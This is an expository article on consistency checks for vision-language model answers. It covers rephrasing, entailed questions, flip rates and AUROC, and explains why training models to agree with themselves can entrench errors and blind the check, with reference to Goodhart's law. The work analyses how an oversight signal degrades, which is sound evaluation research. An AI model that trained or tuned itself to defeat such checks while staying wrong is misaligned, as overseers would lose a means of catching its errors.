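# Training vision-language models to answer consistently, and what this does to consistency as a check on their answers

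## Checking answers about images when nobody has the answer key

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and produces text or, when it controls a robot, actions. Researchers usually test VLMs by visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a question about a given image. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, mention two kinds of user: someone chatting with a program about a picture, and a visually impaired person relying on an assistive device. Newer models also handle specialist images. Hollon (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, describes Neuro-VL, a VLM trained on nearly one million brain-imaging studies that can discuss what a scan shows.

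Researchers usually grade a VLM by comparing its answers with an answer key written by people. This still turns up mistakes on questions that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 visual questions, and none scored above 27.5% on the counting questions. The questions were chosen to be easy for people and hard for models, so this figure does not estimate how often models miscount in general.

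Outside benchmarks, there is often no answer key, so someone has to write one. Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* that this is too costly at the scale that training needs. Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* that correct answers may be unavailable for new tasks and in high-stakes fields. For a brain scan, only specialists could write the answers.

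The available specialists may also be worse at the task than the model. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's general-purpose model got 51% on a set of complex radiology cases, while trainees got 45% and board-certified radiologists 83%. If a hospital had asked its trainees to check the model's answers, the checkers would have been less accurate than the model. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for an expert check. A later exam from the same laboratory also scores how sure a model is. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the best of 16 models scored 758 points out of 2,000 on that exam, compared with 988.7 for human experts, and many models gave wrong findings with full confidence.

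Even experts miss things that a model finds. A press release from Mosaic Clinical Technologies, *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, covers 237,905 exams that radiologists had already read without AI. The company says its VLMs raised the number of expert-confirmed findings by about 40% on average, though this is its account of its own product. Expert panels could confirm the extra findings when shown the cases, so an answer key was possible, but it required a second expert reading.

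A consistency check does not need an answer key. The checker asks the model related questions about one image and flags answers that cannot all be right. Software engineers have long used the same approach, called metamorphic testing, on programs whose correct output they do not know.

### How one answer constrains another

A VLM shown a photograph of a snowy street might answer "winter" to "What season is it?" and "yes" to "Is it the middle of summer?" The two questions come from *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023). The answers contradict each other, so we can tell that at least one is wrong without looking at the photograph.

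The simplest relation is rephrasing, which changes a question's wording but not its meaning, so the answer should stay the same. "Which season does this picture show?" rephrases "What season is it?", and a model that answers "winter" to one and "autumn" to the other has contradicted itself. The image can vary too. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of variant: a reworded question, the same picture in another artistic style, and the same picture with part of an object covered.

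An entailed question is one whose answer follows from the answer to another question. *Sunny and Dark Outside?!* (Ray, Sikka and colleagues, 2019) builds a training method around such questions and requires that their answers be obvious to anyone who knows the first question and its answer. If the first answer is "winter", for example, the answer to "Is it the middle of summer?" must be "no". A program can write many of these questions using rules. The one in *Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) starts from a question and its answer, such as "What room is this?" and "bathroom", and produces three kinds of follow-up. "Is this a bathroom?" restates the answer, "Is there a bathroom in the picture?" asks about something that must be true if the answer is right, and "Is this a kitchen?" asks about an alternative that the answer rules out. The program could produce such follow-ups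 for 67.3% of the questions in a standard VQA dataset.

Entailment often goes only one way. If it is winter, it is not the middle of summer, but if it is not the middle of summer, it could still be spring or autumn. Tascon-Morales and colleagues define this precisely by turning each question and answer into a statement, such as "It is winter", that is either true or false of the image. Statement A implies statement B if B is true whenever A is. Some statements imply each other, such as "The pizza is vegetarian" and "The pizza has no meat on it". Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same image.

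### A contradiction is proof and agreement is not

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form of the argument. Suppose that whenever some inputs stand in a relation P, their true answers must stand in a relation Q. If a model's answers to inputs that satisfy P break Q, at least one of those answers is false. The checker needs to know only the rule, so the model can be far better at the task than the checker is. For example, they tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring certain positions cannot change who is winning, but it moved the engine's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%, so even a novice could tell that at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

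The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, or whether both are. For the photograph of the snowy street, "winter" is right and "yes" is wrong. If the photograph had shown a park in October, both answers would have been wrong.

Agreement between a model's answers does not prove that they are right. Suppose a model is shown a snowy street, says the season is summer, and then answers "yes" when asked whether it is summer. Both answers are wrong, but a consistency check would not flag them because they agree. Ray and colleagues report a real case from a model they had trained for consistency. Asked the size of a small child in a picture, it answered "large", then denied that the child was small and affirmed that the child was large. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, describe an extreme case in which an assistant for chest X-rays answers "yes" to every wording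 of a question about fluid around the lungs, whatever the X-ray shows. Agreement may still make an answer more likely to be right, but how much more likely has to be measured for each model.

Proof from contradiction works only if the relation between the questions really holds. If someone rewords "What season is it?" as "What is the weather like?", the answers "winter" and "sunny" differ but may both be right, in which case the checker has found a false contradiction. Relations based on common sense hold only most of the time. Tascon-Morales and colleagues also pair "Is it the middle of summer?" with "Is there snow on the ground?", but the correct answer to both is "yes" for a photograph taken on a snowy glacier in July. Jing and colleagues use a baseball picture about which a model says that the batter has hit the ball and also that the ball is flying towards him. That is very probably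 a mistake, though the rule it breaks comes from knowledge of baseball, not from logic.

Negation causes particular trouble. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) note in *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of reworded questions about chest X-rays, that a "yes" to "Is there X?" is compatible with a "no" to "Can X be ruled out?" They had one language model write the rewordings and another judge them. The judge kept a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray, and it rejected 93.3% of those that used negation. A second judge from another company disagreed with the first on 42 of 500 pairs, or about one in twelve.

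People make fewer such errors when they rephrase questions. Shah and colleagues collected 121,512 rephrasings from human writers, and a second group of people flagged 1,320 of them, about 1%, as invalid. Simple rules can also work well. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers a question and its answer without the picture, then asked a follow-up question generated by their program. The workers answered 99% of the time, and 97% of those answers were correct. When asked unrelated questions about the same picture, they answered only 13% of the time. *Consistency and Uncertainty* (Khan and Fu, 2024) uses a looser method, in which a small model receives the image and the larger model's answer and writes a question to fit. Khan and Fu say that many of these questions are not rephrasings, although they found the resulting score useful.

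### Measuring consistency, and measuring the check

The flip rate is the share of questions for which the model's answer to at least one rephrasing differs from its answer to the original question. It can be calculated without knowing the correct answers.

Because a single disagreement counts as a flip, the flip rate depends on how many rephrasings the checker tries. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan report flip rates for one medical VLM of 12.4% on questions with three rephrasings, 15.1% with four and 18.2% with five. The definition predicts such a rise, though some of it may have another cause, since the three groups contain different questions. Two flip rates are comparable only if the checkers used about the same number of rephrasings, of a similar kind.

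Two numbers describe how well a consistency check works. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If the check flags 120 of the wrong answers and 80 of the right ones, its detection rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. If it instead flags 20 wrong answers and 180 right ones, its detection rate is 10% and its false-alarm rate is 22.5%, and a flagged answer is more likely to be right than an unflagged one. If the check uses rephrasings, the flip rate is 20% in both cases, because it measures only how often the model's answers change. Detection and false-alarm rates require an answer key, so researchers have to measure them on questions with known answers and hope that they carry over to the rest.

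The literature uses "consistency" for two kinds of measures, and mixing them up causes much confusion. Many are label-based, meaning they require correct answers to compute. Ribeiro and colleagues take only the questions that a model got right and count how often it also gets the follow-ups right. Ray and colleagues call a model perfectly consistent on a set of related questions if it answers all of them correctly, and the consensus score of Shah and colleagues gives credit only for correct answers. A consistently wrong model gets no credit on any of these measures. They are useful as stricter measures of accuracy, but they can't help someone check an answer about a new image, because anyone able to compute them would already have the correct answer.

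Label-free measures use only the model's own outputs. The flip rate is one. Khan and Fu use the share of rephrasings that leave the answer unchanged. Gu and colleagues have a finer score for multiple-choice questions, built from the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. The checker first puts the question with all its options, then asks about each option separately, yes or no. For each option the score combines three probabilities:

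- *m*, the probability of that option in the multiple-choice question;
- *s*, the probability of "yes" when the checker asks about that option alone;
- *n*, the probability of "no" for whichever rival option the model is least willing to reject.

The score for the option is √(*m* × √(*s* × *n*)), and the final score is the highest score of any option. For example, the options might be the four seasons, and the model might give winter a probability of 0.9 both times. If it also gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 when asked about summer, *n* is only 0.2 and the score is about 0.62. If it instead gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 for each other season, the score is 0.9. A model that wrongly favors summer for the snowy street, with equally high and consistent probabilities, also scores 0.9.

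Jing and colleagues report two scores for pairs of equivalent questions, and both require an answer key. "Robust accuracy" requires both answers to be correct. "Consistency" counts a pair as consistent if both answers are right or both are wrong, so a model gets credit for being wrong twice. Where more than two answers are possible, the two wrong answers may contradict each other and still count as consistent.

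When nobody has labelled the images, overseers can check a model only with measures that need no labels, and a model that is consistently wrong can get a perfect score on all of them. A model can be much more consistent than it is accurate. In Chou and colleagues' tests with restyled pictures, the open model Qwen2-VL scored 61.67 for consistency and 21.13 for accuracy before they had tried to make it more consistent.

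Many researchers have trained models on the relations used to expose contradictions, because these relations also make convenient training material. Tascon-Morales and colleagues penalize a model during training when its answers violate a one-way implication. Jing and colleagues reward a model when its answers to two equivalent questions agree. Chou and colleagues adjust a model on each new input, without using correct answers, until its responses to variants of that input converge. If such training works, later consistency checks on the model will raise fewer flags. Anyone running those checks needs to know whether the answers that used to be flagged are now right, or are now wrong however the question is worded.

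## How well agreement predicts a right answer before anyone trains on it

Khan and Fu measured how well consistency predicts a right answer in three VLMs that are now old: ALBEF and BLIP, with about 200 million parameters each, and BLIP-2, which builds on a language model with 11 billion. Nobody had trained these models to answer consistently, so the results give a baseline for judging what such training does to the check.

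Their check uses a small question generator and has four steps:

1. Ask the VLM the original question and record its answer.
2. Give the question generator the image and that answer, and have it write a question that the answer would fit.
3. Put the new question to the VLM with the same image, and note whether it gives the same answer as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are five new questions. The score is the share of them that got the original answer.

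The generator is not given the original question, so the questions it writes can differ greatly from it. When a VLM had answered "big sandwich" to a question about what people were eating, the generator wrote "what is the woman eating?" but also "why are the people hungry?" Given the answer "unicorns" for a picture of surfers, it asked what animals were in the water. Khan and Fu argue that a new question needs only the same right answer as the original, not the same meaning. *FESTA* (2025), a later method for judging when to trust a model, also requires a variant to pose the same task. The question about hunger meets neither standard, and a sensible reply to it lowers the score of the VLM's original answer, which may well be right.

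### What the coverage figures show

Khan and Fu tested the score through selective answering, in which a system may decline a question. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 60 of them wrong has a coverage of 60% and a risk of 10%. Usually, the system answers only when the model's confidence is above a threshold.

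BLIP's confidence alone predicted right answers well on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs that resembled its training data. When BLIP answered only the 60% of questions on which its confidence was highest, it made almost no errors. On OK-VQA, where the questions need outside knowledge, and AdVQA, where people wrote the questions to fool models, it was still wrong about 40% of the time when it answered only the half on which its confidence was highest.

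Khan and Fu then kept only the questions with five agreeing answers and applied the confidence threshold to those. The table shows their results for BLIP, along with the error rates when BLIP answers every question in each group.

| Dataset | Risk allowed | Coverage, all questions | Coverage, five agreeing | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, five agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 5% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 16% | 8–9% |
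| OK-VQA | 20% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 52% | 40–45% |
| AdVQA | 30% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 57% | 50–55% |

On OK-VQA, BLIP can answer fewer questions at the same risk with the agreement filter than with confidence alone. The reported coverage is much higher with the filter only because the two figures are shares of different totals. Only about 40% of OK-VQA questions had five agreeing answers, yet Khan and Fu report a coverage of 0.95 for this group at 40% risk, which is possible only if they counted coverage within the group. So the 0.44 is 44% of that 40%, or about 18% of all OK-VQA questions, whereas confidence alone allowed BLIP to answer 25%. The same holds at the other risk levels. At 40% risk, for example, BLIP could answer about 38% of all questions with the agreement filter and 61% without it.

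Khan and Fu don't give the share of VQAv2 questions with five agreeing answers, saying only that it was higher than on the other datasets. That share would have to be above 84% for the filter to increase the number of questions answered at 5% risk. They print the same VQAv2 figures for ALBEF and BLIP, so one of the tables probably contains a copying error.

The coverage figures therefore do not show that agreement improves on confidence. But the error rates show that agreement carries some information, which matters to a user who sees only the model's answers. Suppose a checker flags every OK-VQA answer that fails to get five agreements. It would do better than flagging answers at random, but by the figures above it would miss about a third of the wrong answers and flag about half of the right ones.

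On AdVQA the check was close to useless. The questions were spread about evenly over the six possible scores, from no agreements to five, so about a sixth of them had five. Flagging all the others would catch about 84% of the wrong answers and about 82% of the right ones. The drop in coverage from 0.09 to 0.04 is weaker evidence, because it rests on fewer than 70 questions (4% of a sixth of 10,000), and ALBEF's coverage at the same risk rose from 0.07 to 0.12. The error rate among all the agreeing answers is stronger evidence. Before any consistency training, BLIP was wrong at least half the time when it gave the same answer six times. AdVQA's question writers had looked for questions that BLIP-like models get wrong, and many of those errors evidently did not depend on the wording.

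### Disagreement as an error signal in newer models

Agreement predicts correctness because a model that is guessing tends to give inconsistent answers. *VisualOverload* (2025), a benchmark of crowded scenes, includes pairs of opposite questions such as "Is it day?" and "Is it night?" On the easier questions about a scene, models gave compatible answers 83.3% of the time on average. On harder questions that required reasoning, this fell to 60.6%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

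Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested changes that should not affect the answer, such as rewording the question or shifting the picture by a few pixels. A single change to the image altered only 4% to 9% of the open models' answers. But with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, about half the questions in one benchmark got a different answer under at least one change to the image or wording. Answers that stayed the same under every change were much more likely to be right. Stability in small open models also predicted which questions much larger commercial models would get right, which suggests that stability partly measures how hard a question is.

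Most recent studies summarize such results as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Unlike a detection rate, the AUROC does not depend on how much disagreement the checker tolerates before flagging an answer.

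Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, ran Khan and Fu's method on newer models. They compared it with semantic entropy, which involves asking the same question repeatedly with some randomness in the model's output, grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread. They also tested their own method, which adds slight noise to the image each time. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-VL and Google's Gemma 3.

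| Test set | Model | Rephrasings | Repeated samples | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (outside knowledge) | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.731 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| | Gemma 3 | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| MMVet (mixed reasoning) | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.587 | 0.716 | 0.781 |
| | Gemma 3 | 0.646 | 0.722 | 0.778 |
| VILP (misleading questions) | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.515 | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| | Gemma 3 | 0.540 | 0.660 | 0.665 |

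On ordinary questions, agreement across rephrasings predicts a right answer moderately well. On VILP, where the question suggests an answer that the picture contradicts, it predicts barely better than chance. This matches the AdVQA result, which came from models several years older. A rephrasing usually keeps whatever in the question misled the model.

Rephrasing a question can also cause false alarms. When Huy and colleagues varied the wording and the image together, the answers grouped more by wording than by image. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects how a model handles language, and is little evidence of whether it has read the image correctly.

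How well agreement predicts a right answer depends heavily on what the check varies. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, used charts because a program can redraw the same data in another style without changing the correct answer. They drew each chart eight ways and tested three open models. Agreement across the redrawings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, while agreement between repeated samples on a single drawing scored 0.06 to 0.16 lower. Each model gave conflicting answers to 59% to 73% of the questions but got at most 44% wrong on a single drawing, so flagging every disagreement would also flag many right answers.

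Most of the useful variation came from switching between two plotting programs. Changes of color or font made no measurable difference. Khanbayov and Kurban discovered by accident how much the switching mattered, when a space in a folder name stopped one program from working and their software drew every chart with the other without warning. In that run, agreement across redrawings predicted right answers less well than agreement between repeated samples or the model's token probabilities. With both programs working, agreement across redrawings beat the repeated samples on all three models and the token probabilities on two of them. Someone checking answers with rephrasings could make the same mistake by using many that differ only trivially.

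The most recent figures come from *VLM-UQBench*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose models include Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8. They first tested whether uncertainty scores could identify unclear inputs among photographs and questions from blind users. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, semantic entropy separated poor photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.81, and vague questions from clear ones with 0.83. To test whether the scores could also detect wrong answers, they altered images or questions about synthetic scenes so that some right answers became wrong. Across several kinds of score, including some based on token probabilities, the median AUROC for detecting these new errors was only 0.69.

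Even a high AUROC for identifying poor photographs may have little to do with disagreement among the answers. On Google's open model Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone identified these photographs with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model declined to answer 71% of questions about poor photographs, and refusals are easy to recognize by their length.

### Errors that every version shares

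Khanbayov and Kurban also worked out when agreement can guarantee a right answer. Suppose a model answers very many versions of a question. Let *p* be the share of right answers and *b* the share of the most common wrong answer. The wrong answers are spread out to degree *L* if *b* is at most (1 − *p*)/*L*. In that case, no wrong answer can have a share above 1/*L*, because *p* cannot be negative, so any answer with a larger share must be right.

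A model is shown a photograph of a snowy street and asked, "What season is it?" If its wrong answers are always split equally between spring, summer and autumn, *L* is 3, and no wrong answer can make up more than a third of its responses. Answering "winter" 40% of the time is then enough to show that winter is right. If all its wrong answers are "autumn", *L* is 1, and even complete agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *L* is always 1.

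In the chart experiment, when the most common answer was wrong, the median *L* was only 1.33 to 1.50, depending on the model. An *L* of 1.5 would require agreement above 67%, and an *L* of 1.33 above 75%. Because these are medians, the wrong answers were even more concentrated in half of the cases, and such a threshold would not rule them out. A checker also cannot calculate *L* for a new question without knowing the answer.

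Many errors survive redrawing, as Khanbayov and Kurban found in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026). Of 900 answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave about charts, 97 were wrong yet stayed the same in at least three quarters of the redrawings. Repeated sampling flagged only 23% of the 39 such errors they tested, with the threshold set for a 14% false-alarm rate. Rewording the question while also redrawing the chart exposed none of the ten they tried, although they had selected these errors for surviving redrawing.

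Entailed questions have the same weakness. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models classic visual illusions and asked opposite questions about them, such as whether two shapes were the same size and whether they were different sizes. They also altered the drawings so that the usual answer became wrong. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, answered both questions correctly for 91.7% of the original illusions but only 4.5% of the altered ones, apparently because it recognized the illusion and gave the usual answer.

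Checking these answers for contradictions causes no false alarms but would miss most of the errors. Across all the images, including versions without the illusion, GPT-5 got both questions right in 61.2% of pairs, contradicted itself in 7.7% and gave two compatible wrong answers in 31.1%. The check would catch only about one faulty pair in five. Illusions are an unusually hard test, and the rate on everyday pictures may be quite different. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the chest X-ray models with the lowest flip rates were also those whose answers most often stayed the same without the image.

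A model that contradicts itself more often can be easier to check. Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered both illusion questions correctly in 55.7% of pairs, somewhat fewer than GPT-5, but it contradicted itself in 22% of pairs. Checking for contradictions would therefore catch about half of the pairs in which it got at least one answer wrong.

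## Why training on a check can weaken it

A consistency check is useful if wrong answers fail it more often than right ones do. How much more often depends on the model, and training changes the model. Once a developer has trained a VLM to stop contradicting itself, the detection and false-alarm rates measured before that training no longer apply to the model.

### What it means for an answer to pass

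Let P(w) be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, P(r) the share that are right, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. An answer passes if the check does not flag it. Wrong answers pass with probability 1 − D and right ones with probability 1 − F, so by Bayes' rule the chance that a passing answer is wrong is

P(w)(1 − D) / [P(w)(1 − D) + P(r)(1 − F)]

Suppose a VLM answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. The check flags 180 of the wrong answers and 60 of the right ones, so D is 60% and F is about 8.6%. Of the 760 answers that pass, 120 are wrong, or 15.8%, which is roughly half the risk a user would assume from the model's 30% error rate alone. Of the 240 flagged answers, 180 are wrong, or 75%.

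This depends on D being larger than F. If the two are equal, the terms 1 − D and 1 − F cancel, and a passing answer is wrong with probability P(w), like any other answer. D and F are equal, for example, when the check flags nothing.

### Repair, entrenchment and spread

Suppose the developer trains the model until it never contradicts itself on these questions. This could happen in several ways. In repair, the model learns to give the right answer to most of the questions it used to answer inconsistently, which corrects 150 of the 180 flagged errors. In entrenchment, wherever the model had given a wrong answer, it now gives that answer consistently, so all 300 errors remain. In spread, it also changes 20 right answers to match its wrong answers to other wordings of the same questions.

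| | Wrong answers | Flagged | Passing | Wrong among passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | 240 | 760 | 120 (15.8%) |
| Repair | 150 | 0 | 1,000 | 150 (15.0%) |
| Entrenchment | 300 | 0 | 1,000 | 300 (30.0%) |
| Spread | 320 | 0 | 1,000 | 320 (32.0%) |

The flip rate is zero after training in every case, so the user cannot tell from the check which case has occurred. A user who still relied on the old figure would expect about 16% of passing answers to be wrong. That is about right after repair, but only half the true figure after entrenchment.

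Repair clearly helps a user who accepts every answer without checking, since accuracy rises from 70% to 85%. It is less clearly good for a hospital where a specialist rereads every flagged answer. Before training, she would have corrected 180 errors and missed 120. After repair, no answers are flagged, so she misses all 150 remaining errors, but she also has 240 fewer answers to reread. If she rereads 240 answers picked at random instead, she will find about 36 of the errors and miss 114, which is about as good a result as before for the same work. The same random rereading would leave about 228 errors after entrenchment and about 243 after spread.

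All three outcomes have been observed, though in a language model working on mathematics. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for being confident, whether or not it was right. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, so it kept both its right and its wrong answers. Two other wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong. The experiment rewarded confidence, not agreement between wordings, but He, Zuo and colleagues argue that both kinds of reward amplify whatever the model already prefers.

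Amplifying an error on one problem did not always harm the model's answers to others. In another experiment, after training on six problems for which the reward mostly favored wrong answers, the model correctly answered two other problems that it had been getting wrong. It had also learned to answer these two correctly when it trained on them directly, so their answers may have been unusually easy to change.

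### A better model with a weaker check

Consistency training can make the check less informative even if the model does not get worse on a single question. This effect is easy to confuse with making the model consistently wrong. Suppose training corrects all 180 flagged errors and leaves every other answer unchanged. Accuracy rises to 88%, and the 120 remaining errors were already consistently wrong, so the check had always missed them. The detection rate still falls from 60% to zero, because training has fixed every error the check could detect.

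Wrong answers can also come to agree more often without consistency training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 language models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else the same. He drew eight answers to each problem and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of four-option science questions, it rose from 65% to 77%.

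Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The average share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. This could have distorted the comparison, since the problems that a model still gets wrong when reasoning may be ones that attract a single wrong answer. But Althoubi also looked only at problems that produced several errors both with and without reasoning. In all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems, the wrong answers still matched each other more often with reasoning, which made the remaining errors harder to spot by looking for disagreement.

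A developer who reports that accuracy rose has therefore given good evidence against widespread entrenchment, but has not shown that the check still works.

### Errors that every wording shares

Whether an error survives pressure to agree depends on whether it varies with the wording. This is easiest to see with questions whose answer is a number. Write the model's answer to wording *i* as *t* + *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *t* is the true number, *b* is the error that all wordings share, and *e*ᵢ is the part that varies and averages zero across the wordings. If we square the errors and take their mean, the cross terms 2*be*ᵢ add up to zero, and what remains is

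mean squared error = *b*² + *v*

where *v* is the variance of the answers. The difference between the answers to two wordings is *e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ. The shared error *b* has dropped out, so comparing the answers with each other cannot reveal it.

For example, a model might answer 13, 15, 15 and 17 to four wordings of "How many birds are there?" when the photograph shows 20. The average answer is 15, so *b* is −5, the variance is 2, and the mean squared error is 25 + 2 = 27. If training makes the model answer 15 every time, the variance falls to zero, but the error is still 25. If the model always answers 17 instead, the error is 9, and if it always answers 13, the error is 49. All three outcomes are perfectly consistent, so a reward for agreement alone is the same for each.

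Agreement can do more harm with yes-or-no questions, because the model cannot settle on an average of "yes" and "no". Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let *q* be the share of wordings that get the right answer. The shared part of the error is (1 − *q*)² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), which add up to 1 − *q*, the error rate. If *q* is 0.75, settling on the more common answer cuts the error rate from 25% to zero. If *q* is 0.25, it raises the error rate from 75% to 100%, because the model was right only when it departed from its usual answer. If the user's own wording used to get the right answer, it now gets the wrong one, which is how errors can spread from some wordings to others.

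Errors that do not vary are common, and they do not seem to become rarer in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked language models trivia and science questions and identified the errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. As models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. For one Llama model, semantic entropy separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but from repeated errors with an AUROC of only 0.46.

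That fall follows almost by definition, since the repeated errors were chosen for showing no spread. Other methods also did worse on them, which is more informative. The AUROC of the model's own token probabilities fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and that of a classifier trained on its internal states fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Repeated errors therefore resemble right answers more than other errors do, even in the model's internal states. But they are often specific to one model. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model repeated an error every time.

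### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here, agreement among a model's answers is used to measure whether they are right, and training the model to answer consistently makes agreement the target.

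Goodhart's law is usually stated too loosely to predict how much harm to expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, made it precise by writing the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the gap between M and G. They represent optimization by considering only cases where M is above a threshold, then raising the threshold. The effect on G depends mainly on the tails of ξ, meaning how often it takes extreme values. If large gaps are very rare, as in a normal distribution, a very high M usually comes with a high G. If ξ is heavy-tailed, so that huge gaps are uncommon but not very rare, the highest values of M come almost entirely from the gap.

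El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when the goal G lies between 0 and 1 and the gap between M and G is heavy-tailed, G first rises as the threshold goes up, then falls back to where it would have been with no optimization. A high correlation at the start gives little protection. They suggest that even if M and G have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive.

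*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal and distinguishes four outcomes. Some of the examples in the table are earlier results that assume independence.

| Outcome | What happens as the measure rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed gap |
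| Benign | The measure stops being informative, but the goal still reaches its maximum | Goal and gap both normal, goal more variable |
| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed gap |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed gap that tends to be largest where the goal is low |

In the benign case, training a model to answer consistently also improves its answers, but by the end consistency no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

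These theorems apply to consistency training only loosely. An agreement score lies between 0 and 1, so if we score answers as right (1) or wrong (0), the gap between the two scores is at most 1 in either direction and has no heavy tail. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a related danger, in which a model gets an enormous reward without improving at the real task, despite a penalty for drifting from its original behavior. They note that a bounded reward prevents this. The gap also depends on the goal, since the score can overrate only wrong answers and underrate only right ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow for such dependence but work out only two cases, and neither looks like this one.

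Training also differs from raising a threshold on M because it changes answers instead of selecting among them. Raising the threshold keeps the answers that pass and discards the rest. In the 1,000-answer example, this increases the share of right answers from 70% to 84.2%, and it cannot make any answer wrong. After training, the share can end up at 85%, 70% or 68%. Applying the theorems to whole models, as if training picked one from a large set for its high agreement score, would require knowing how accurate the most consistent models in that set are, which is the question we started with.

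A bounded score isn't necessarily safe to train on. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained programs in small simulated worlds, such as grids, on rewards that differed somewhat from the true ones. All the rewards were bounded, but in 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as they optimized the substitute reward harder.

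Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The possible ways of behaving form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. Optimization moves the program in the direction of the substitute reward until it meets a face, then along the face toward a corner. If the directions of the substitute and true rewards differ enough, moving along the face leads away from the true goal. They prove that stopping early enough avoids this loss, but choosing when to stop requires some idea of how far apart the directions are, which agreement scores alone do not provide.

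### Reasons to expect agreement to favor the truth

The most important reply to the argument is that right answers tend to be more stable than wrong ones, so training a model to answer consistently should move its answers toward the correct ones. In models that haven't been trained for consistency, agreement among answers predicts correctness moderately well on ordinary questions. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this idea for classifiers, which sort images or other inputs into classes.

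Wei and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, a classifier trained on imperfect pseudo-labels, and also trained to agree across near neighbors, will correct many of the errors in those pseudo-labels. The first assumption, expansion, is that any fairly small group of pictures from one class, such as dogs, grows by at least some factor greater than 1 when we add all the pictures that differ only slightly from those in the group. The second, separation, is that very few pictures have near neighbors in another class. Under these assumptions, any small group of misclassified dog pictures has near neighbors that the classifier labels correctly, so the classifier cannot keep those errors without giving different answers to near neighbors.

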